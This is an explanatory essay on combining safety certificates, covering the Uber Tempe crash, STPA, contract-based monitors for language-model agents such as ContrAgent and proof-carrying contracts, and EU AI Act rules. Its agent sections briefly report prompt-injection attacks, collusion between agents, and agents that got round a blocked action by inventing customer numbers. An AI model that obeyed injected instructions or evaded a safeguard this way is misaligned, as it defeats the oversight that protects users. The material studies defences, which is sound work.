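Nobody had certified Uber's system, so the crash was not a case of two certified systems failing together. The federal government had no safety standard or test procedure for automated driving, and Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with an operator in the car. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which is some evidence of safety, but no independent body had judged whether it was enough.

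The Volvo met every federal safety standard that applied to it. According to the NTSB, it still met them after Uber added its equipment and switched off the emergency braking, because no standard required emergency braking. Uber could therefore disable a useful safety function without invalidating any certificate.

There was also some evidence that the Volvo's braking worked. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. That result was sound, but the tested car had its braking system switched on, unlike the Uber car at the time of the crash.

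The Tempe case therefore supports a narrower claim than the Wi-Fi case, where two correct proofs left a gap between them. In Tempe, the existing certificates did not cover the function that mattered, and nobody had shown that the modified car was as safe as the original. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It did not list the decision to switch off the Volvo's braking as a separate cause, but found that this decision had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk.

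### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that engineers confuse safety with reliability. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing toxic waste. If a driver brakes too late to avoid a collision, the brakes have still worked as their designers specified.

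Her best-known example is the crash of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded, which engineers expected. The software treated these signals as proof of landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The legs and the software both met their specifications. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in contrast to a component failure accident, where a part breaks.

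In the Tempe crash, some parts worked as designed and others failed. Uber's system reported no faults and held back the brakes as its designers intended. But it also mistook a person for a vehicle, and the operator was watching television when she should have been doing her job. The Mars crash is therefore a purer example of Leveson's point.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the conditions under which engineers can safely analyse parts separately and combine the results. The parts must operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. There must be no feedback loops, and studying interactions in pairs must be enough. An aircraft's weight meets these conditions, so engineers can weigh each part and add up the results, but safety often does not meet them.

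Some methods do not need conditions this strict. The taxiing aircraft was a feedback loop, but researchers could combine proofs about its parts because each proof included explicit assumptions about the rest of the loop. Leveson's argument is strongest against methods that calculate how often each part fails and treat the combined figure as a measure of safety.

### STPA applied to the test car

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a control problem, so it starts with the accidents to prevent and works down to the parts. Its four steps might look like this for the test car.

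**1. Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people involved find unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, such as "the car does not keep a safe distance from people". The analyst restates each hazard as a constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from people". The analyst also decides what counts as part of the system, which for this car should include the operator and her supervisors.

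**2. Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they get. Three controllers could work the brakes: Uber's system, the Volvo's system and the operator. The diagram would show that Uber's system switches off the Volvo's and then relies on the operator. It would also show that the operator gets no signal when Uber's system starts to hold back the brakes, and that her supervisors get little information about whether she is watching the road.

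**3. Look for unsafe control actions.** *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For braking, they might be:

| Type | Example in the test car |
|---|---|
| Missing command | Nobody brakes for a person in the car's path |
| Unsafe command | The system brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, with traffic close behind |
| Wrong timing | The system brakes only after a one-second pause |
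| Wrong duration | The system releases the brakes because an object's label has changed |

Uber's pause reduced the second danger but made the first and third worse. The second danger was worth taking seriously, since Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of these.

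**4. Explain how each unsafe action could happen.** A controller may have a wrong process model, which is STPA's term for its picture of what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a lander whose computer turns off the thrusters because it has wrongly registered a landing. In Tempe, Uber's system treated the woman as travelling along the next lane when she was crossing it. A correct command may also go wrong on its way to the brakes, for example when two systems send commands at once.

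Uber and Volvo had found that last problem, and switching off one system solved it. An analyst would then go back to step 3 and ask who or what now brakes for a pedestrian. That could lead to a requirement that some automatic system must always be able to brake fully for a person in the car's path, however the software labels them. A second requirement could be that supervisors must find out quickly when an operator stops watching the road. Uber made changes along these lines after the crash, including a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

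The accident report makes this example easier to write than it would have been in 2017, so the example can't show that STPA would have prevented the crash.

### The same argument about AI models

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's argument to AI. (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two classes.) They argue that a model's results on tests of fairness, robustness, safety or alignment describe only one component, so although responsible design requires them, they are not enough to show that a deployed system is safe. They say this holds even for a large general-purpose model that seems to do everything by itself, because people still choose its data, its uses and the procedures around it.

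One example is a model that US healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had cost. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been concerned about bias. Another is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had fatal accidents after Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the new airliner. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, in ways that pilots had not been told about.

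The paper argues from past disasters and reports no new experiment, but the cases in which safe models or agents failed together support its main point. Its definition of an AI system is harder to use because it includes staff incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces", and no auditor could examine all of those for a certificate. An auditor would have to draw a narrower boundary, as STPA's first step requires.

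### What better parts can do, and what the analysis costs

Leveson does not deny that broken parts cause accidents. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, show unreliable scenarios and unsafe scenarios as two overlapping circles. Better components help in scenarios that are both unreliable and unsafe, and the Tempe crash was at least partly one of these. Uber replayed the sensor data with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber was testing its own software, but the result suggests that better perception and prediction could have prevented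 the crash even with the Volvo's braking off.

The NTSB's explanation doesn't depend on Leveson's theory either. It describes layers of protection that Uber removed or weakened one by one, which is close to the older view of accidents that she wants to replace. Both accounts lead to much the same advice here, which is to check what protection remains whenever a layer is removed.

System-level analysis also takes time and skill. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes Leveson's approach as demanding because the analyst must model the whole control structure, including the organisation. But Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

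The result also depends on who does the analysis. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives. An analyst who left Uber's supervisors out of the diagram might never have asked who checks on the operator. Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024) says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. His *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) presents a more formal version of the last step, partly because beginners can get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find missing scenarios. That should make the results more consistent, but it can't guarantee a complete list of scenarios. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* concedes that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, although they can often prevent whole classes of accident without doing so.

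Specialists who favour a systems approach also disagree about which method to use. For the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), Stanton compared eight methods of investigating accidents, using the Tempe crash as the test case. One was CAST, which is based on the same theory as STPA but is meant for accidents that have already happened. Stanton relied on expert judgment and recommended two others, Actor Map and AcciMap, for investigating road collisions in Britain.

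A much simpler check could have exposed the missing braking in Tempe. Before converting the cars, Uber could have listed what the Volvo did to protect pedestrians, then tested whether the converted car still did all of it. But this check covers only the original car's protections, so it would not have revealed dangers introduced by the automation, such as an operator who stops watching because she rarely has to intervene. Finding those dangers requires a broader analysis, though not necessarily one that follows Leveson's four steps.

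## Contracts for AI agents: proposals to make certificates combine

With the Volvo's emergency braking off, Uber's system depended on an attentive operator, but nobody had to show that she would be attentive. A contract makes this kind of dependence explicit, so an engineer can look for the guarantee that supports each assumption. In 2026 several groups proposed contracts for agents built on language models. These agents are hard to certify as a whole, partly because the same instruction can produce a different plan each time.

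### Three layers around a care robot

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks around an agent, each with its own contract. In its example, a caregiver in a home for elderly people tells a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., check on the residents, bring water if needed and disturb nobody during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which then passes through the layers.

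| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised caregiver made the request | The plan visits only permitted rooms and follows the home's policies | Rejects a plan that enters during rest hours or leaves out the water |
| Operational | The plan meets the user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in conditions it is certified for, within a speed limit | Blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor |
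| Functional | Conditions are as certified and the speed limit holds | No collisions and no excessive force | Stops for a resident in the corridor and limits the arm's force when it hands something over |

Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, as in the assume-guarantee rule for the taxiing aircraft. Lower layers also report back to higher ones. If someone has moved the furniture in room 18 and the robot can't deliver the water, the functional layer reports this to the operational layer, and the user layer can then make a new plan.

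Bensalem and colleagues argue that no design with fewer than three layers can do this, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. Before the robot sets off, a checker can read the instruction and the plan, but neither shows that a procedure will close room 15. Sensors can detect the closure before the robot enters, but not whether the arm will press too hard, because the arm hasn't moved yet. So a certificate for a filter that reads only plans cannot cover the room closure or the arm's force, however good the filter is.

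That much is convincing, but the proof that three layers are the minimum supports only the need for three kinds of check at three times, not for three separately certified parts. Its conclusion is that a two-layer design must either break a requirement or "implicitly reconstruct" the three stages, so a single program that checks the plan, then the room, then the arm would count as three layers. Bensalem and colleagues reply that hidden boundaries make a program harder to audit, which is a good practical reason for separate layers.

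They also argue that the operational and functional layers cannot be merged, because the functional layer needs an assessment of the surroundings that stays fixed while the robot moves. But in their design the operational layer keeps checking during execution, which is necessary because a procedure could begin in room 12 while the robot is on its way there. One monitor could presumably check both the room and the arm. It is also unclear what the third layer would check for an agent that only books flights, since it has no arm.

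### The chance that every requirement holds

These contracts are probabilistic, meaning that each layer keeps its guarantee in some share of runs. How often the whole system succeeds depends on whether the layers fail in the same runs.

Suppose a system has four requirements and each holds in 95 per cent of runs. As with the hospital's four certificates, all four may hold in as few as 80 per cent of runs, which happens if no run breaks more than one. If all the failures fall in the same runs, all four hold in 95 per cent. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent. In general, for n requirements with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

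> p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

When the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. With twenty requirements that each hold in 95 per cent of runs, the lower limit is already zero, and even if failures are independent, all twenty hold together in only 36 per cent of runs. To be sure of 95 per cent overall without knowing how the failures overlap, a developer would need each requirement to hold in 99.75 per cent of runs.

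The chain rule of probability gives an exact answer instead of a range:

> P(all hold) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

The probability that all four requirements hold is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3), where P(2 | 1) is the probability that requirement 2 holds in runs where requirement 1 holds. If the first factor is 0.95 and the others are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, all four requirements hold in 91.2 per cent of runs. The later factors can be this high when an early check removes cases that would have failed later requirements.

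The extra precision makes the method somewhat less modular. To measure P(2 | 1), testers must give the second layer the plans that the first one lets through, so they need both layers. If the vendor replaces the first layer, different plans get through and the later factors may change. Bensalem and colleagues describe the factors as independently estimable, but this holds only while the earlier layers stay the same. They acknowledge that a new language model would require new estimates throughout.

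For the care robot, they assume that the three layers succeed in 95, 90 and 92 per cent of runs. All three then succeed together in at least 77 per cent of runs, or in 78.7 per cent if the layers are independent. With more favourable conditional probabilities, the chain rule gives 85.7 per cent, which would still mean that some guarantee fails in one run out of seven. They chose these numbers as illustrations, based loosely on tests of similar components, and ran no experiment.

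One of their formulas, presented as a better lower limit, is also wrong. It starts from the original lower limit and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. But this sum counts a run in which all three layers fail as a success, so it is an upper limit. In their own example, the supposed lower limit is 83.0 per cent and the exact value is 82.6. The error is small here, but it grows when all three layers tend to fail together, as they might if they use the same language model.

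The 82.6 per cent also conflicts with the 85.7 per cent from the chain rule. Both formulas are exact, so they would agree if their inputs were consistent. The chain rule's conditional figures imply that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3 per cent of runs, while the other calculation uses 2 per cent.

### Numbers that do not belong in the formula

All of these formulas need the probability that a run meets a requirement. The ε and the allowance δ in a privacy budget both describe a comparison between two datasets, so neither gives that probability, although δ looks more like a failure rate.

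Fairness gaps don't fit either. If men reach the hiring assistant's shortlist 5 percentage points more often than women, that doesn't make the assistant "fair in 95 per cent of runs". The care robot's three layers check one round at a time, so they could all approve every round even if the robot brings water to some residents less often than to others with the same needs.

A buyer can still put confidence in a certificate into the formula, as the hospital did. A confidence of 95 per cent is the probability that the auditor's finding about ε is true. Multiplying it by the share of rounds without a collision would give a number with no clear meaning.

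### Backups that fail together

So far, every requirement had to hold. With backups, one success is enough, so shared failures make the system less reliable rather than more. Suppose two filters each miss 5 per cent of harmful messages. If their misses are independent, 0.25 per cent of harmful messages get past both. If they miss the same messages, 5 per cent get past both, because the second filter catches nothing that the first missed.

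Bensalem and colleagues are inconsistent about shared failures. They correctly explain that shared failures make the lower limit for their three layers too pessimistic, but elsewhere they warn that more shared failures mean more risk. When all layers must succeed and each layer's failure rate is fixed, more overlap means fewer failed runs, though the warning would be right for backups.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, because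 students had made mistakes on the same unusual cases. This was about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent.

Backups can still help. If the two message filters showed a similar tenfold excess, they would jointly miss 2.5 per cent, half as much as one filter alone. But a certificate that claimed 0.25 per cent would understate the rate tenfold.

Language models may be more alike than the students were, because developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes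 even when they came from different developers.

That result counts against systems in which several models vote, because a shared wrong answer can win. It is less informative about two filters that only accept or reject messages. A tester needs to measure how many harmful messages get past both, which is easy for someone with access to both filters. Bensalem and colleagues suggest making at least one layer different in kind, for example by basing the functional layer on equations for the robot's motion instead of a language model.

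### ContrAgent: blocking calls that break a rule

A developer can also enforce some rules directly, without estimating how often the agent follows them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a tool that monitors an agent's tool calls, the commands the agent uses to act on other software. A contract might require approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and sends the agent the reason.

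ContrAgent translates each contract into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the calls in order and tracks what has happened so far. It can therefore enforce rules about the order and number of calls, such as "at most two transfers", even when each call would be harmless alone. It also records whether an assumption or a guarantee failed. If a contract assumes that another service supplies valid permissions, and the service does not, ContrAgent does not attribute the failure to the agent.

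The contracts combine easily because they all concern the same sequence of calls. ContrAgent runs the automata side by side and allows a call only if no automaton rejects it. Before deployment, it also checks for contracts that contradict each other, such as one that allows at most five calls and another that requires more than seven.

Xiao and colleagues prove that live blocking and a later review of the full record reach the same verdict on a contract if its assumption held and any violation of its guarantee becomes irreversible at some point in the run. The rule "send a confirmation after every refund" does not meet the second condition, because the agent could always send the confirmation later. ContrAgent can remind the agent to send it, but can only declare a violation when the session ends.

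The enforcement tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model reviews each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

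With a weaker model, written rules blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. This helps certification, because a developer can replace the model without losing the enforced rules. The replacement can still make the agent less capable, since the weaker agent completed only 68 per cent of permitted tasks.

The 98 per cent may be hard to match elsewhere. When Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to recorded sessions from 23 models, ContrAgent caught only about 75 per cent of the unsafe sessions. They attribute the misses to requirements the contracts did not cover. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software the tool started from, so an independent test would be useful.

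ContrAgent's guarantees assume that the surrounding software reports every call truthfully and that the people who reviewed the contracts got them right. The tool also can't judge harm in ordinary text. In replays of attacks that hid instructions in material the agent read, ContrAgent cut the success rate across 22 models from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. Of the attacks it missed, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call that it could have blocked.

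### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires more of the agent, which must supply a mathematical proof before each tool call that the call respects the contract. A program called the Airlock writes the statement to be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is difficult, so the part of the system that everyone has to trust can stay small.

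In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof that the booking meets the contract, and the Airlock refuses it. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock refuses that too. The Airlock can't detect the commission or the trick, but it can block both actions because neither can be proven to meet the contract.

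Let C be the set of states that satisfy the contract, where a state records things like money spent and documents sent. Let D(s) be all the states that could occur during a call that starts in state s, according to a model of the tool. Leaving aside changes while the proof is being checked, the agent must prove that

> for every s in C that fits what the agent can see, D(s) is not empty and D(s) ⊆ C

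So the call has to be safe whatever the hidden facts are and however the outside service responds. D(s) must also contain at least one state. Otherwise, a call that the model did not cover at all would satisfy the contract, because there would be no state in D(s) to violate it.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds from its start until it closes, for every possible agent, including a malicious one. They also provide a version of the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The guarantee rests on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions. Four are about the Airlock:

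- Its proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
- It starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between calls.
- It runs as designed.
- The agent has no other way to act on the world.

The remaining assumptions are about whether the mathematics matches the world. The tool models must include everything that can happen during a call, the records must be accurate, and the contract must express the protection that the parties want. As with Wi-Fi encryption, a correct proof would not guarantee that protection if one of these assumptions were false, for instance because a payment service charged a fee that its model left out. Here, though, Ciliberto and colleagues list the assumptions and propose naming someone responsible for each.

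They also show how to reuse certificates for separate tools. A payment module and a booking module can each come with proofs that its model covers what the tool does and that its records stay accurate. These guarantees carry over to the combined system if running one module never affects the other in a way the other's description rules out. For example, a merchant may collect an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, which is fine if the payment module's description allows charges to arrive while the module is idle. Engineers have to check this condition for each combination of modules, but they don't have to repeat each module's proofs.

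New records that link modules need their own check. Suppose the agency adds a list of completed purchases. An entry that means "the hotel issued a confirmation" stays true after a cancellation, but one that means "the family has a room" becomes false, even though the list hasn't changed.

The overall contract has to require some protections separately because no single module can guarantee them. With two payment services, for example, each module can guarantee that charges stay below its own limit, but neither can guarantee that the two limits add up to no more than €2,000.

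A contract can also be useless to the people who signed it. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine one that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could prove that every step met the contract and still book an unusable trip. They suggest that language models could draft contracts and search for such oversights, but the evidence on drafting is discouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated planning tasks into a formal language. Its translations were grammatical 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2 per cent of the time. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but someone still has to check that the contracts they draft have the right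 meaning.

Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time, or how much useful work the agents complete. The rules they describe also mostly concern a single run. For instance, the passport rule tracks where the document goes but does not limit what an outsider could work out about the family from the agent's other messages.

### What joining agents does to the cost

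Both systems supervise one agent at a time. Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across agents to future work, and Ciliberto and colleagues develop their theory for one agent under one contract. Bensalem and colleagues also limit their design to single agents. Their user layer checks that a request comes from an authorised person but does not check messages from other agents, so it is not designed to stop an agent from copying a teammate's cheating. They propose a further layer that would trace each instruction back to a person.

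The computation needed to check joined agents as one system grows quickly. If three agents each have 1,000 possible states, checking them separately means covering 3,000 states, but together they have up to a billion combinations. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions, and exhaustive checking is still infeasible for long tasks. Checking each agent separately takes less computation but misses collusion, failures that spread and misplaced trust between agents. None of the seven safety systems that Dantas and colleagues compare in detail fully addresses these problems.

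Contracts could avoid checking most of the billion combinations, as they did for the taxiing aircraft, if each agent's guarantee were strong enough to support its neighbours' assumptions. Such guarantees are hard to find for language models, because a contract can limit which tools an agent uses far more easily than it can guarantee that its messages are true.

Blocking bad actions may not be enough to complete a task safely. Dantas and colleagues report that in one experiment a safeguard stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer numbers. The survey gives this finding its lowest rating for certainty because it comes from one study of two fairly small models. ContrAgent's much better results suggest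 that the problem is not universal, and it may help that ContrAgent tells the agent what to do next.

Checking can be fast when designers fix the connections between agents in advance. AgentProof, one tool in the survey, checks the diagram of which agents and tools can pass work to which others, and takes under a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows it examined, 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. The tool cannot check plans that agents make up as they go, so a developer who wants this kind of certificate has to give the agents less freedom.

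## How standards and laws combine separate certificates

The contracts proposed for AI agents are voluntary, so a developer can ignore them. Standards bodies and lawmakers can decide what an auditor must examine, who is responsible for the whole system, and which changes require a new check. Their rules for AI are still vague about how separate findings combine, whereas older rules for secure computers, cars and aircraft are much more exact.

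### NIST's advice to weigh the properties together

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Because addressing them individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness", NIST asks the organisation to judge the whole system in the setting where people will use it. The organisation decides how much each characteristic matters there, chooses measures and thresholds, and resolves conflicts between characteristics openly and for reasons it can defend. It then weighs risks, costs and benefits to decide whether to use the system.

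The hospital from the first example would consider its four certificates together and ask, for instance, whether stronger privacy justifies slightly less equal shortlisting rates. NIST points out that measurements can show how large such a trade-off is, but not how to settle it.

According to the same guidance, trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. This is somewhat at odds with balancing characteristics against each other, because excellent privacy could then never make up for poor fairness. A sensible compromise would be to set a minimum for each property and allow trade-offs only above it. But the framework sets no minimums, so no system can fail it, and nobody outside the organisation has to check the result. NIST is now revising the framework.

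### One assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest rules for permitted systems cover those it classes as high-risk. The hiring assistant would be one of them, since the European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts job applications as an example. Articles 9 to 15 contain seven requirements:

- Article 9: managing risks
- Article 10: the quality of the data
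- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: automatic records of what the system does
- Article 13: information for the organisations that use it
- Article 14: human oversight
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The European Commission's *Article 8* states that the same high-risk AI system must meet all the requirements, although summaries such as *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, go through them one by one.

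The hospital's four headings do not match this list. Article 15 covers security, and Article 9 covers most of safety. Fairness appears mainly in Article 10, as a duty to look for bias in the data and correct it. A separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers privacy and applies alongside the AI Act.

The Act deals with combinations mainly in *Article 9*. The provider, here the vendor, must consider how the requirements affect one another when applied together, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall judgment matters because small risks add up, as they did for the hospital's four certificates.

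Article 9 gives no method for calculating the overall risk and sets no limit on it. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The vendor could warn the hospital against adding a filter for gaps in employment, but it can't test every filter a customer might add.

Lawmakers have settled one conflict between privacy and fairness. To find out whether the assistant disadvantages an ethnic group, the vendor may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which privacy law normally protects. An amendment published by the Council of the European Union (2026) allows the vendor to use this information if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised data, would not be good enough. The vendor must delete the information once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the permitted storage period ends. Deleting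 it protects applicants but makes the fairness test harder to repeat when the model changes.

The vendor also carries out the final assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets a procedure with no outside assessor for hiring software and most other listed high-risk uses. Providers of biometric systems such as face recognition can assess their own systems only if they fully apply certain official standards or specifications. Products such as medical devices follow the procedures of their own sector. Making the vendor responsible for the whole system is better than having four auditors and nobody in charge, but the vendor has an interest in the result. The Commission can later require outside assessment for hiring software.

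### Giving credit for another certificate

Under *Article 42* of the Act, a system with a certificate from an approved EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only "in so far as" the certificate covers what that article requires.

The hospital's "secure" certificate would not qualify because it is based on two weeks of attempted break-ins and was not issued under an EU scheme. A recognised certificate for the web service and database might still not cover attacks on the scoring model, such as planting misleading records in its training data. Article 15 also covers those attacks, so the vendor would have to address them separately.

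This is a sound way to reuse a certificate, because the certificate counts only toward the parts of a requirement that it covers. Article 9 also still applies. A certificate for the encryption in release 3 could help with Article 15, but the vendor would still have to notice that the encryption prevents the safety filter from reading messages.

The 2026 amendment added a similar route through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices. The new paragraph treats a qualifying system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements, without repeating the words "in so far as". That limit is in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the introduction to the amendment confirms that it still applies. Someone who read only the new paragraph could easily think the credit was unlimited.

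The amendment also revised the rules on components from other companies. If the vendor buys its chat model from a supplier, the two must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. Free open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt. The agreement should help the vendor find out what a component's certificate assumes. It is not a contract in the engineering sense, because the supplier does not have to guarantee how the model will behave.

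### When the provider has to assess the system again

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, this includes any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change in the system's purpose. Encrypting messages before they reach the filter would probably count.

As an exception, a system that continues to learn after release does not need another assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the first one. This resembles the rule that covered the taxiing aircraft's scenarios in any order. The exception works only if the first assessment covers the whole range of planned changes.

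Changes outside the system do not count as modifications. The hospital's applicants may change, or another company may release a model that makes the chat model easier to misuse. The Act relies on monitoring after release to catch such problems, and Article 9 requires the provider to use the results when it reviews the risks.

None of these requirements applies to hiring software yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the European Union said the standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

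Even after December 2027, the hospital could legally buy an assistant that nobody had assessed under the Act. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design.

### Certificates for how a company works

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was available. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

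That standard covers the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control its work. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires such procedures. The standards for the AI system itself, including its accuracy and security, were still in development.

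ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. An auditor checks whether an organisation has policies for AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. The certificate applies to the organisation and a stated range of its activities. It does not show that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or secure, so a certified vendor could still sell a biased scoring model.

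Such a certificate can still support the others. A good management system would have required new tests of the underwater vehicle after its engineers changed it, and an auditor could check whether a company follows such a rule. This gives a buyer some reason to believe that any technical certificates the company has are up to date.

### How older industries reuse certificates

The best evidence that component certificates can be reused comes from industries that have reused them for years. All of these industries set conditions on reuse, most of which concern assumptions.

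Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It includes a procedure for evaluating a combination of two products that have already been evaluated separately, such as a database and the operating system it runs on. The database may rely on the operating system to keep other programs away from its files, so evaluators check whether the operating system's evaluation covered that function. If it didn't, they need new evidence. They then test the two products together and look for weaknesses that neither has alone.

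This provides limited assurance, because even the highest of the standard's three levels for such combinations covers only attackers with fairly modest skills and resources. Smart cards reach much higher levels through a different procedure. The team that evaluates the chip writes a detailed report for the team that evaluates the card's software, including conditions the software must meet. The second team checks that the software meets them and attacks the finished card. Reusing an evaluation seems to work best when the first evaluators pass on much more information than a certificate contains.

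Carmakers face a similar problem with parts such as microchips, which suppliers design before they know which vehicle will contain them. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the safety requirements and operating conditions it assumed, and the carmaker must check that they hold in the vehicle.

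Suppose a chip supplier assumes that another device will shut the chip down within 10 milliseconds of a fault, but the carmaker's device takes 50. The carmaker then cannot simply rely on the supplier's analysis. It can install a faster device, ask for a different chip, or show that the delay is harmless in this car. A purchaser of an AI model could use the same procedure, but an assumption such as "future applicants resemble past ones" would be harder to write down and test than a 10-millisecond shutdown. ISO 26262 also deals mainly with faults, so it barely covers a detector that works as designed but still mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle.

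Aviation authorities have traditionally been the most cautious. In a 2002 report for NASA, the computer scientist John Rushby explained that they certified whole aircraft, engines and propellers, but had no established way to certify software separately from the aircraft that used it. He asked what separate certification would require.

Rushby started from the assume-guarantee rule and concluded that certification needs more, because an aircraft also has to survive when a part breaks. He therefore separated normal from abnormal conditions and required three kinds of proof:

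- The part does its own job safely.
- Its guarantees to other parts are true.
- If it fails, the failure does not cause a disaster or set off further failures.

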